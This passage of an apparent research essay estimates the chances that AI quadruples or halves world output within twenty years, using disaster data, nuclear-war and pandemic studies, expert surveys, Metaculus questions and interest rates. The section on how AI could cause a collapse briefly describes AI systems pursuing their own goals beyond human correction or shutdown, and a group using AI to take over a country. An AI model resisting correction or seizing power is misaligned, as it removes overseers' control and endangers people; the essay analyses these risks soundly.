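The sizes of the disasters roughly follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme events are much more common than under a normal curve. If z is normal output divided by output in the disaster, then for large disasters the chance of exceeding a given z is proportional to z^−3.5. A 50% fall has a z of 2 and a 71% fall about 3.5, so about 15% of the disasters that halve output per person should reach 71%. Of the ten, only Germany's did. The exponent has a standard error of 1, and moving it by that much either way changes the 15% to roughly 9% or 26%.

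These odds are for single countries, not for the world total. The Second World War caused 25 of the disasters, with an average fall of 37%, yet world output nearly doubled over the twenty years around it.

The historical data also miss some of the damage. Barro and Ursúa found that Maddison had filled gaps during crises with doubtful assumptions. He assumed that Germany's output followed a straight line from 1944 to 1946 and that Mexico had no slump during its revolution. These assumptions distort the depth and timing of a fall, but they matter much less for a twenty-year multiple, which depends only on the two end years.

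Recovery from these disasters is often incomplete. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* found that countries later regained about half of the consumption they lost. According to *Recovery from economic disasters*, the average output loss rises above 26% in the first few years, stays above 20% for as long as twenty years, and takes more than fifty years to disappear. But an economy that ends up 20% below a path of 3% annual growth has still grown by 44% over twenty years, so an ordinary disaster with a poor recovery would not come close to halving output.

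### What a halving would require

The next table uses the production function from the earlier discussion of AI and growth (A × capital^0.3 × labour^0.7) to show how much of each input a disaster would have to remove. Here A covers trade, energy supplies and working institutions as well as technology. The last column assumes 3% growth in the other nineteen years.

| What the disaster removes | Loss that halves output at once | Loss that leaves it halved after twenty years |
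|---|---|---|
| People only | 63% | 83% |
| Capital only | 90% | 98% |
| Productivity (A) only | 50% | 71% |
| The same share of people and capital | 50% | 71% |
| The same share of all three | 29% | 47% |

Destroying capital is the least likely way to halve world output, because losing a given share of capital reduces output by a much smaller share, and survivors can rebuild. Losing people, capital and productivity together is the most dangerous. A disaster that removed 47% of each would do as much lasting damage to output as one that killed 83% of people and left everything else intact.

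England's experience in the Black Death suggests that large losses of workers and productivity happen together. If 55% of workers died and nothing else changed, the function gives a 43% fall in output. The mortality and income figures imply a fall of 58%, as if productivity had also dropped by about a quarter. This is only a rough check, since the function's exponents come from modern economies and medieval farming depended heavily on land.

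The function probably understates the damage in a modern economy because it assumes that firms can make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. Trucks without fuel can't deliver food, however many drivers survive. Such bottlenecks, which could also hold back an AI boom, would make a collapse worse.

### Nuclear war and pandemics

Researchers disagree widely about whether and how quickly an economy would recover from nuclear war. In *Global Nuclear Effects*, Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025) count more than thirty economic studies from the 1950s to the 1980s and only a few since. Most of the Cold War studies predicted that the United States would recover. In a 1973 model by the economists Dresch and Baum, US output returned to 80% of its pre-attack level within nine years of a 500-megaton attack, about 33,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A 1982 report from the Cato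 Institute, an American think tank, estimated that recovery would take 40 to 50 years, if it was possible at all.

Much of the disagreement is about A. The optimistic studies mostly assumed that courts, property rights and markets would keep working. In 1987, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead modelled how shortages would spread between industries. They found that an attack on a few bottlenecks such as oil refining could starve most Americans and leave the survivors at a near-medieval standard of living for decades. In another scenario, 60% of the population died and 40% of industry was lost. With the simple production function, that implies a 55% fall in US output.

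Most of these studies cover only the United States, which produces about 15% of world output at PPP. For a war to halve world output, the damage would have to spread to other countries. *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could destroy 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure, and that broken supply chains could raise the loss of industrial output to 25%. Attacks designed to knock out electrical equipment could increase that loss. But industry is only part of the economy, so even a 25% loss of industrial output would fall far short of halving world output.

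Famine could do much more damage. Live Science's *'Nuclear winter' from a US-Russia conflict would wipe out 63%* describes a simulation in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, crops fail and 63% of the world's population dies. That death toll would immediately halve output even if everything else stayed intact. For output to still be half its starting level after twenty years of 3% growth, lost capital and broken trade would have to cut it by a further 43%, which seems quite possible after such a war.

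The size of the risk from nuclear war is very hard to estimate. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, considers both its likelihood and its consequences highly uncertain. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, a scientific panel set up by the United Nations in 2025 is now conducting the UN's first study in decades of the global effects of nuclear war.

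Pandemics have done less economic damage than wars in modern times. Marketplace (2009) quotes an article in which Barro ranks the influenza of 1918–20 as the fourth-worst global economic event since 1870, responsible for 13 of the 158 depressions then in the sample. An engineered pathogen could be far deadlier. If one killed 40% of people everywhere, and productivity fell by a quarter as it seems to have done in medieval England after the Black Death, world output would fall by about 48%. If output grew by 3% in each of the other nineteen years, it would end the period 9% below its starting level. So even a worldwide pandemic as deadly as the Black Death would probably not halve world output over twenty years, unless the recovery failed.

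### How AI could cause a collapse

AI could contribute to a collapse through misuse, conflict, or people losing control of it. Misuse would mostly make older dangers more likely. Someone might use AI to design a pathogen, or to attack power grids and payment systems. The losses would come from deaths, destroyed equipment and broken trade, as in other disasters.

Countries could also fight over AI. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive lead might attack its data centres or chip factories, and the rival might retaliate. Stoutland and colleagues expect new technologies to increase nuclear risks and make them harder to predict. They list Virginia, Beijing and London as the world's largest data-centre hubs, all in countries with nuclear weapons.

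The automation that makes a fourfold rise in output possible could also make a halving easier, because an economy that relied on AI would have more to lose from such an attack. If AI systems did 80% of work and an enemy destroyed the data centres that ran them, labour would fall by 80% and output by 68%. People could return to some of their old jobs, but perhaps not quickly if they had lost the skills.

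The third possibility is that AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. In the worst case, this ends in human extinction. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas included this outcome in a chart it published in June 2025. The chart, in Wynne and Derr's *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, shows US output per person since 1870 and several paths to 2050. One path continues the historical growth rate of 1.9% a year. Another adds 0.3 percentage points for a decade, which raises output per person by only a few thousand dollars by 2050. The other two assume a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses human intelligence and changes the economy rapidly and unpredictably. In the first of these, machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends, and in the second they turn on people. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas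 Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* describes the first as shooting vertically upwards and the second as collapsing to zero.

The two extreme lines are hypothetical, and the chart gives no probabilities for them. Wynne and Derr see little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either and regard the 0.3-point boost as more reasonable. That is a fair summary of the output data. But growth figures could hardly show early signs of extinction, so finding no sign of either path in them is weaker evidence against extinction than against the boom.

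A boom could also cause a collapse without hostile machines, as in Roodman's simulation of an economy that uses up natural resources such as clean water or the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. This result depends on the assumption that the rate at which production damages the environment stays the same however bad things get. Real societies could switch to cleaner energy and use it to purify water or store carbon.

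A crash after a boom would have to be extremely deep to count as a halving. If output grew by 30% a year for ten years, it would reach almost 14 times its starting level. It would then have to fall by 96% to reach half its starting level.

### The missing disasters

Past human extinctions can't appear in anyone's records. Suppose the chance of extinction in each twenty-year period is 0.1% in one world and 10% in another. After ten periods, the first world has a 99% chance of having survivors and the second has a 35% chance. But survivors in either world would find ten periods without an extinction. On this reasoning, a record without extinctions doesn't help us tell which world we live in.

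One reply is that survival is evidence for the safer world. Philosophers disagree about whether this inference is valid, but even if it is, surviving ten periods favours the safer world by less than three to one. A longer record of survival would be stronger evidence that the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids is low. But we have no such record for nuclear weapons, which have existed for about four twenty-year periods, or for AI more capable than any yet built.

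This problem applies much less to a halving that leaves survivors. If a disaster had destroyed 71% of world output in the past two centuries, at least hundreds of millions of people would have survived it, and historians would know about it. The lack of any such event is evidence that such disasters are rare.

A milder version of the problem affects the national data. Barro and Ursúa note that an economy close to total destruction is unlikely to produce statistics, so the worst cases tend to drop out. They excluded Malaysia and Singapore, which have no output figures for several years around the Second World War. Including them without those years would have made disasters look rarer than they were. Adding China, Russia and Turkey to the later sample reduced this bias.

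### Why output is a poor measure of an AI catastrophe

Output and welfare have not always risen and fallen together. British output rose during both world wars, but consumption per person fell by 17% in each because the extra production went to the military. In the United States, output per person had fallen 16% by 1947 as the country demobilised after the Second World War, but Barro and Ursúa found no fall in consumption.

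AI could widen this gap greatly. If machines did 90% of all work and every human died, labour would fall by 10% and output by only 7%. Growth of 3% a year would make up the loss within three years, provided the machines could run the economy alone. Roodman suggests that an AI doing the accounts a century from now might count the welfare of artificial minds as part of world output. In a less extreme case, a small group could use AI to take control of a country and keep most of its output, leaving everyone else poor while GDP grew rapidly.

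The probability of an AI catastrophe could therefore be higher than the probability of a halving. A forecaster who expects machines to keep producing after such a catastrophe could reasonably think a halving very unlikely and still see a substantial risk that AI will kill or disempower most people.

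## What do forecasters, economists and markets expect?

Most economists and experienced forecasters expect growth to stay within its historical range for decades, even if AI advances quickly. If their median forecasts for the United States held for the whole world, output would rise by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 over twenty years. A minority expect growth fast enough to quadruple output in that time, and forecasters on Metaculus have put the chance of a very sharp boom before 2050 at 43%. Few of these forecasts cover a halving of output.

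### The largest survey on AI and growth

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its survey with researchers at several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 401 members of the American public and 38 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents spent an average of about eight hours on the questions. Only 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey, so those who did may not be typical. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and location changed the results little.

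Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do as cheaply and reliably as a person by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it.

- **Slow:** AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
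- **Rapid:** AI can surpass the best human workers, finish years of research in months or days, and control robots that work in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The other groups gave the rapid scenario a 13% to 18% chance. By late 2026, AI had already gone beyond parts of the slow scenario, in which it rarely solves difficult research problems even in 2030.

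Respondents then forecast average US growth for 2025–29 and 2045–49, first overall and then for each scenario. The table gives the results for 2045–49. The figures in brackets show how many times larger output would be after twenty years of growth at that rate. The last column is a high-end forecast, the rate that the typical respondent thought growth had a 10% chance of exceeding.

| Group | Overall median | Median if AI progress is rapid | High-end forecast if AI progress is rapid |
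|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (1.6) | 3.5% (2.0) | 7.0% (3.9) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (1.6) | 4.0% (2.2) | 7.0% (3.9) |
| General public | 3.0% (1.8) | 4.5% (2.4) | 7.1% (3.9) |
| AI experts | 3.0% (1.8) | 5.3% (2.8) | 9.3% (5.9) |

Only the AI experts' high-end forecast would quadruple output, though the other three come close. The matching low-end forecasts, which growth had a 10% chance of falling below, were 1.0% for economists and superforecasters, 2.3% for AI experts and 2.5% for the public. The AI experts also differed widely among themselves, a spread the medians don't show. A quarter of them expected growth of 10% or more in the rapid scenario, enough to multiply output by 6.7 over twenty years.

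These are growth rates for one country over five years, so the multiples are only illustrations. Respondents expected slower growth before 2045, even with rapid AI progress. When the researchers linked the economists' rapid-scenario forecasts, US output in 2050 was about 2.3 times its 2025 level, and that covers twenty-five years, not twenty. But the world has recently grown about 1 percentage point a year faster than the United States. Adding a point to the rapid-scenario medians raises the twenty-year multiple to 2.4 for economists and 3.4 for AI experts. The gap between world and US growth could shrink if the United States gained more from AI than other countries did.

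The researchers also combined each group's answers into one probability distribution. In the rapid scenario, the chance that US growth would average more than 10% in 2045–49 was about 5% for economists, 6% for superforecasters, 7% for the public and 10% for AI experts. In the overall forecasts, that chance was around 1% for every group.

### What the medians hide about catastrophe

The survey is less informative about the chance of output halving. In their overall forecasts, the economists put the chance that US output would shrink over 2045–49 at about 7%, but most such cases would be ordinary long slumps. Output would have to fall by about 13% a year to halve in five years.

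Some respondents expected something much worse. Respondents were to enter −100% if they thought human economic activity might cease. One economist did so for the low-end forecast, citing at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. A superforecaster put the chance of human extinction at 40% if anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. The same forecaster thought AGI was more likely than not by 2050. Together, these estimates imply at least a 20% chance of extinction by then.

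These answers barely affect the group medians, which depend on how many people give a low answer, not on how low it is. The economists' median low-end forecast was still growth of 0.4% a year. So we can't conclude from the medians that respondents thought the chance of a collapse was negligible.

### How respondents used the historical record

Past growth was the superforecasters' main reason for their forecasts and one of the reasons economists mentioned most often. Economists also cited ageing populations, trade wars, shortages of energy and chips, and the time firms take to adopt new technology.

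Two superforecasters took base rates from different reference classes in the same record and reached very different forecasts. One started from the postwar boom, when US output grew by 5.3% a year from 1949 to 1969, and forecast the same rate for 2045–49 even if AI progressed slowly. Because a shortage of workers had limited the postwar boom, this forecaster expected automation to allow faster growth, about 8% with moderate progress and 10.4% with rapid progress. The other started from official projections and thought that population might matter more than AI by 2050.

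The survey's web pages also displayed past growth prominently, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have pulled answers too close to it. The forecasts are therefore not fully independent of the historical record, so someone who starts from past growth and then moves towards the survey's median partly counts the same evidence twice.

Even so, the economists were more optimistic than most official and private forecasters. Their forecast of 2.5% annual growth for 2025–29 is higher than eight of the nine other forecasts the researchers collected. For 2045–49, the two other available forecasts are 1.3% and 1.6%, which would multiply output by only 1.3 to 1.4 over twenty years.

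Economists expected similar growth before the current AI boom. In 2018, Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus published a survey of experts on growth to 2100. In their main results, median growth in world output per person was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If population grows by 0.9% a year, world output would multiply by 1.8 over twenty years at the median rate, and by 2.2 at a rate one standard deviation higher. Davidson examined this survey's missing tails.

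### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham argues that growth forecasts differ mainly because people disagree about how capable AI will become. If that is right, news about AI progress should gradually make the forecasts converge.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute split up the variation in the answers and reached the opposite conclusion, that economists mostly disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy. About 80% of the variation in the economists' 2045–49 forecasts was each person's own uncertainty. Another 19% came from people expecting different growth in the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% came from people giving the scenarios different probabilities.

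That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030, fifteen years before the growth being forecast. One respondent expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 in every case, while another expected it to level off. If two people agreed about AI in 2030 but disagreed about AI in 2045, the calculation would count that as a disagreement about economics. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so people may have imagined very different AI systems. But the split was similar for 2025–29 (16% and 0.3%), a period that AI progress after 2030 couldn't affect.

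A second sample supports the researchers' view. In February 2026 they put a shorter version of the questions to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts regularly. The panel's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey. Growth forecasts differed less between the two surveys. For 2045–49 with rapid progress, the panel's median was 4.0% for economists and 6.0% for AI experts, compared with 3.5% and 5.3% in the main survey. The panel has different members, so we can't be sure how much of the difference reflects changing opinions.

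### The Metaculus forecasts

Forecasters on Metaculus think growth could become much faster. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked them whether such a doubling would happen before 2050. They put the probability at 34% in December 2024, with a range of 5% to 50%. By October 2025 the estimate had risen to 43%, with 92 people forecasting.

The four-year test comes from Paul Christiano's definition of a slow AI takeoff, as AI Impacts explains. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth on record.

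A four-year doubling would still not guarantee a fourfold rise over twenty years. If growth were 3% in the other sixteen years, output would multiply by

2 × 1.03^16 = 3.2

Output would have to grow by an average of 4.4% a year in those sixteen years to reach four times its starting level. That seems likely if such a boom came early enough, because growth would probably speed up before the doubling and stay high afterwards. For example, if output doubled over eight years and then again over the next four, it would quadruple in twelve. But the question runs to 2050, so a doubling in 2046–49 would count even though it would come too late for a twenty-year forecast made today.

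| Question on Metaculus | Estimate | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Will output double over some four-year period before 2050? | 43% | October 2025 |
| If human-level AI is developed, will world growth reach 30% in any of the next fifteen years? | 58% | October 2025 |
| When will output first be 30% above its previous peak? | January 2055 | October 2025 |
| How long after AGI will output first be 25% above every earlier year? | 3.35 years | July 2026 |

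Unlike the 58%, the January 2055 estimate doesn't assume that anyone develops human-level AI. Its range runs from December 2035 to 2123. The 3.35-year estimate, from Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, does assume that AGI arrives. In a copy from October 2025, a nearly identical estimate had a range from 1.6 years before AGI to 13.7 years after it.

Metaculus's 43% is hard to reconcile with the survey. Superforecasters and AI experts gave only about a 1% chance that US growth would average more than 10% in 2045–49, and a four-year doubling of world output needs almost twice that rate. The questions differ, since the Metaculus one covers any four years before 2050 and a boom could be over by 2045, but that can't plausibly explain a fortyfold gap.

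Who answers probably matters more, and neither the Metaculus estimate nor the survey's should be treated as the consensus. People choose which Metaculus questions to answer, and a question about explosive growth is likely to attract people who take the idea seriously. They also have little incentive to be accurate on a question that won't be settled until 2050. The survey has the opposite problem, because it recruited mostly people outside AI companies and showed them historical growth.

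### Why published forecasts differ so much

The fourteen forecasts in Cunningham's comparison fall into two groups partly because they answer different questions. Most of the low ones estimate what firms could save by using AI for tasks it can already help with. Acemoglu, whose forecast is the lowest, assumes that AI can affect 20% of tasks in the US economy and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. That comes to

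0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all tasks

Acemoglu then assumes that AI cuts labour costs by 27% on each of these tasks. Since labour is only part of total costs, productivity rises by at most 0.71% over the decade.

Several other forecasters use the same method or inputs. Economists writing for the European Central Bank and the IMF applied Acemoglu's method to Europe. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, also uses the 23% figure. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements based their main assumption partly on an earlier Goldman Sachs forecast. The twelve low forecasts therefore provide much less evidence than twelve independent studies would.

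The highest of the twelve comes from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. They suppose that AI makes people who do cognitive work 30% more productive. This work accounts for about 60% of the economy, so output rises by 18% over ten years. Faster innovation also adds a percentage point to annual growth. Together, these effects nearly double productivity over twenty years. With population growth of 0.9% a year, total output would rise by a factor of about 2.3.

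The two very high forecasts estimate what would happen to growth if AI took over most or all human work, without estimating how likely that is. Most of the low forecasts leave out the possibility that AI becomes much more capable. Averaging the two groups would therefore not give a meaningful forecast.

### What interest rates can tell us

Investors have money at stake, so market prices might be more informative than surveys. Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in an essay whose title states that markets are not expecting "aligned or unaligned AI in the next 30 years". Aligned AI does what people intend. The essay shared first prize in Open Philanthropy's contest for challenges to its own views on AI (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

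The argument uses real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. People have less reason to save and more reason to borrow if they expect to be much richer in twenty years, and no reason to save if they expect to be dead by then. Either expectation should raise long-term interest rates. Those rates were low when the three economists wrote, so they concluded that investors expected neither outcome soon or that markets were badly wrong.

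In a simple version of the theory, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and

real interest rate = impatience + growth in consumption per person + yearly risk of extinction

When the future is uncertain, the twenty-year rate depends on the whole range of possible outcomes. The next table shows how the rate would change if people held other expectations instead of being certain that consumption per person will grow 2% a year.

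| What investors expect over twenty years | Change in the real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Output certain to quadruple | +4.0 points |
| 50% chance that output quadruples | +1.6 points |
| 10% chance that output quadruples | +0.3 points |
| 10% chance of extinction | +0.5 points |
| 10% chance that consumption per person halves | −0.9 points |

Low interest rates are good evidence that investors don't consider a fourfold rise nearly certain, but they don't rule out that investors see a 10% chance of one. An extra dollar is worth little to someone who has become rich, so a possible boom only slightly lowers what people will pay for a bond today. A possible collapse raises it by more, because savings would be most valuable then. Interest rates could therefore be ordinary even if investors saw some chance of both.

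The theory also assumes that most savers would share in the boom. If people expect AI to take their jobs while the gains go to a few owners, they may save more, which would lower interest rates. Government borrowing, central banks and inflation risk also move rates, often by more than the 0.3 points in the table. Investors who expect a boom may not have enough money, or be able to wait long enough, to move the bond market.

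More recent evidence doesn't suggest that bond investors expect a boom. In 2025, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. If investors had taken the releases as a sign of much faster growth, yields should have risen. Investors could have expected slower growth, or thought that extreme outcomes such as extinction or unlimited abundance had become less likely.

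High share prices for AI companies don't necessarily show that investors expect faster economic growth either. Investors may expect these companies to take profits from other firms or to earn a large share of an economy that grows at its usual pace.

### Does a poor record on AI mean a poor record on output?

Forecasters have sometimes badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and AI experts predicted when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters typically expected this in 2035 and AI experts in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

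An error that large is a reason to give the rapid scenario a higher probability than the 13% superforecasters gave it. It is a much weaker reason to raise forecasts of world output, because solving olympiad problems adds almost nothing to output until firms can use the same skill. People who expected fast AI progress were right, but forecasts of ordinary growth have also been right so far, since world output grew at its usual 3% to 4% a year from 2022 to 2025.

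Correcting for any underestimate of AI progress would also not raise the economists' growth forecasts by much. If they had been certain of rapid progress, their median forecast for annual growth in 2045–49 would have been 3.5% instead of 2.5%. Over twenty years, growth at that rate would multiply output by 2.0 instead of 1.6. For output to quadruple, they would also have to be underestimating how much capable AI raises growth.

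Nobody has a track record on that question. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic events in the near future, where starting from base rates works well. It works less well when a trend breaks, which may be why their olympiad forecasts were less accurate than the AI experts'. Even if AI experts are better at predicting what AI can do, they may not know how quickly hospitals, builders and governments will use it. The growth forecasts for 2025–29 will be the first test, but they may come too early if most of the effect on output comes only after AI has taken over a large share of work.

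## How should the historical base rate be combined with evidence about AI?

A forecaster can start from the historical base rate and adjust it for evidence about AI, or they can estimate how likely transformative AI is to arrive soon and how likely it would then be to quadruple world output. Transformative AI here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at or below human cost. The two methods should agree, so a large gap between them means at least one input is wrong. Defensible inputs give a chance of a fourfold rise in the next twenty years of anywhere from under 1% to about 30%. The range is wide mostly because forecasters disagree about AI and its effects.

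### Which past cases count?

Several reference classes seem reasonable for world output, and they imply very different chances of a fourfold rise in twenty years.

| Reference class | Record | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty-year periods since 1820, using the size of each multiple | ten periods, the highest 2.4 | 0.2% to 1.2% |
| The same periods, using Laplace's rule | no fourfold rise in ten | 8.3% |
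| Changes of growth regime | two in 27 doublings of output | about 3.5% |
| General-purpose technologies | no fourfold rise from steam, electricity or computing | 20% |
| Growth since 10,000 BCE, in Roodman's model | growth rising with output | about 80% (for 2019–39) |

General-purpose technologies are those that most industries eventually use. The 20% estimate comes from applying Laplace's rule to only three cases, so it mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption. The slow spread of electricity and computers suggests a much lower figure.

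A technology can also leave its reference class. *Multitudinous outside views* suggests that Hanson would compare AI with supposedly game-changing technologies that have not yet attracted much investment. After the recent investment boom, AI no longer belongs in that group.

Kahneman's advice on choosing a class, quoted in *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), was to look at more than one and to think harder if they disagree. Here the highest answer is 400 times the lowest, and an average depends almost entirely on how much weight the highest one gets. Suppose a forecaster gives 95% of the weight to a class that implies 1%, and 5% to Roodman's model. The average is

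0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 80% = 5%

and four of those five points come from Roodman's model. Cutting its weight to 0.5% brings the average down to 1.4%. The model's poor fit since 1990 is a reason to give it little weight, but doesn't tell us whether 5% or 0.5% is right.

### The dispute over outside views

In June 2008, Hanson argued in *Outside View of Singularity* that people who write about a future leap in machine intelligence imagine the details and forget how quickly errors build up in such reasoning. He preferred to extrapolate from past changes in growth regime, which suggested that another was perhaps overdue.

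The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that November in *The Weak Inside View* (2008). He accepted that the outside view works for problems that closely resemble many earlier ones. He also accepted that engineers can calculate a result nobody has seen before when all the parts are predictable, as with a moon rocket. But he thought both methods fail when the underlying causes change, and that the best we can do then is reason loosely about the new causes. His example was the steady improvement of computer chips, which depends on human engineers. If minds running a million times faster took over the work, he thought progress ought to speed up, though he wouldn't say by how much. He asked how surprised Hanson would be if the historical pattern failed, and Hanson put the chance at between a quarter and a half.

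In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky described Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline, which would have been an accurate forecast. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many others from it. AI has no comparable set of past cases. Hanson likened it to farming and industry, another writer likened it to failed prophecies of a new world, and Yudkowsky could have likened it to the origin of life. He called this exchange of rival comparisons "reference class tennis".

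Hanson answered that he had made many other arguments about AI besides the extrapolation. He also saw inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum. He judged an argument by whether its concepts had proved reliable elsewhere, and he doubted that "intelligence" and "self-improving" had.

Yudkowsky's objection is strong for world output, because if AI replaces most labour, the ten twenty-year periods since 1820 come from an economy that worked differently. But his alternative implies only that growth should speed up, which would be true whether output multiplied by 2.1 in twenty years or by 27. Forecasting a fourfold rise also requires an estimate of how much growth will speed up.

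In *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed dropping the term "outside view". He wrote that people now use it for trend extrapolation, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, and even dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class, and objected that the term gives the other methods a reputation based on the success of reference classes. One reviewer replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful distinction, and recommended asking people what they mean by the term. In growth forecasting, counting past twenty-year periods, extrapolating 12,000 years of acceleration and deferring to a survey of economists are all "outside views", but they can fail for different reasons.

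Roodman defends using his model alongside the conventional forecast of slowing growth because their disagreement exposes assumptions, such as the idea that constant growth needs no explanation. He doesn't take the label "outside view" very seriously, since it fits both his smooth acceleration and Hanson's series of jumps. He also points out that giving his model even a little weight makes extreme outcomes much more likely, as in the averages above.

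### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a starting probability, or prior. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if output is going to quadruple, divided by the probability of seeing it if output isn't. A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so to reach even odds, the evidence must be 99 times as likely if output is going to quadruple as if it isn't. If the prior is 1 in 12, the odds are 1 to 11 and a ratio of 11 is enough.

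| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 55 | 499 |
| 1% | 11 | 99 |
| 3.5% | 3.1 | 28 |
| 8.3% (1 in 12) | 1.2 | 11 |

A ratio of 99 is very hard to reach. Even evidence certain to appear before a fourfold rise would reach it only if it had at most a 1 in 99 chance of appearing when no such rise was coming.

Progress in AI's abilities doesn't meet that standard, because many people, including the median economist in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, expect fairly ordinary growth even with very capable AI. Suppose the progress seen by late 2026 had an 80% chance if output is going to quadruple and a 20% chance if it isn't. That ratio of 4 raises a prior of 1% to 3.9% and a prior of 1 in 12 to 27%.

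Evidence that AI is removing the weak links would count for more. Cheap robots that could build houses, repair wiring and care for the sick would undermine one of the main reasons for expecting slow growth. Unusually fast growth would be stronger evidence still. If a fourfold rise in output had a 50% chance of including three straight years of growth above 6%, without a slump to recover from, and the chance of seeing such years otherwise was 1%, then seeing them would raise the probability of a fourfold rise from 1% to 34%. But much of the twenty years would have passed before such evidence arrived.

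Bets give a rough idea of how much evidence people think they have. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The bet is worth taking for MacAskill's side only if the chance of such growth is above 20%, assuming a dollar is worth as much to them in a boom as without one. Someone who put that chance at 1% before considering AI would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25 to join them.

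### Counting the same evidence twice

We can multiply likelihood ratios only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose AI passes five tests, and it was twice as likely to pass each one if output is going to quadruple as if it isn't. Multiplying the five ratios gives 32, which raises a prior of 1% to 24%. But if one improvement in the underlying model led to all five results, the true combined ratio may be little more than 2, which raises the prior only to about 2%.

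A forecaster can make the same mistake without noticing when choosing a prior. They might choose the 3.5% from past regime changes because AI looks like another industrial revolution. That choice already uses some of the evidence about AI, so applying the full ratio afterwards counts that evidence twice. Double counting can also lower a forecast. Recent growth of about 3% is part of the record behind the 0.2% to 1.2% range, so a forecaster who starts from that range can't treat recent growth as new evidence against a boom.

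Experts have seen both the growth record and the latest AI systems, so their forecasts overlap with the base rate and the evidence about AI. It is safer to use these forecasts as inputs to a calculation, or as a check on its result, than to multiply them in as extra evidence.

### Splitting the forecast in two

Instead of choosing a likelihood ratio, a forecaster can separate the futures in which transformative AI arrives early from those in which it doesn't:

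P(fourfold) = P(early AI) × P(fourfold given early AI) + P(no early AI) × P(fourfold without early AI)

P stands for probability. If "early" means by 2036, at least ten of the twenty years from late 2026 to late 2046 remain for faster growth.

The inputs in the next table are illustrative.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of early transformative AI | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of a fourfold rise given early AI | 5% | 20% | 50% |
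| Chance of a fourfold rise without early AI | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
| **Total chance of a fourfold rise** | **0.7%** | **6.4%** | **30%** |

In the middle column, the calculation is

0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 0.5% = 6.35%

The historical base rate belongs in the third row, because the record contains no transformative AI. It adds less than half a percentage point to the total in every column. The record also helps us judge the second row, because it includes national booms and the slow spread of earlier technologies.

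Expert estimates don't settle the first two rows, partly because they cover different periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of 13% to 18% for rapid AI progress run only to 2030, while Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds of explosive growth cover the whole century.

Doubling either of the first two inputs in the middle column raises the total to about 12%, while doubling the third raises it only to 6.7%. However, the third row also covers AI that falls short of the definition. In the weak-links model described earlier, automating 62% of the economy could be enough to quadruple output if displaced workers moved easily to other tasks. Someone who expects AI to do half of all work by 2036 should therefore use a figure above the historical base rate in the third row.

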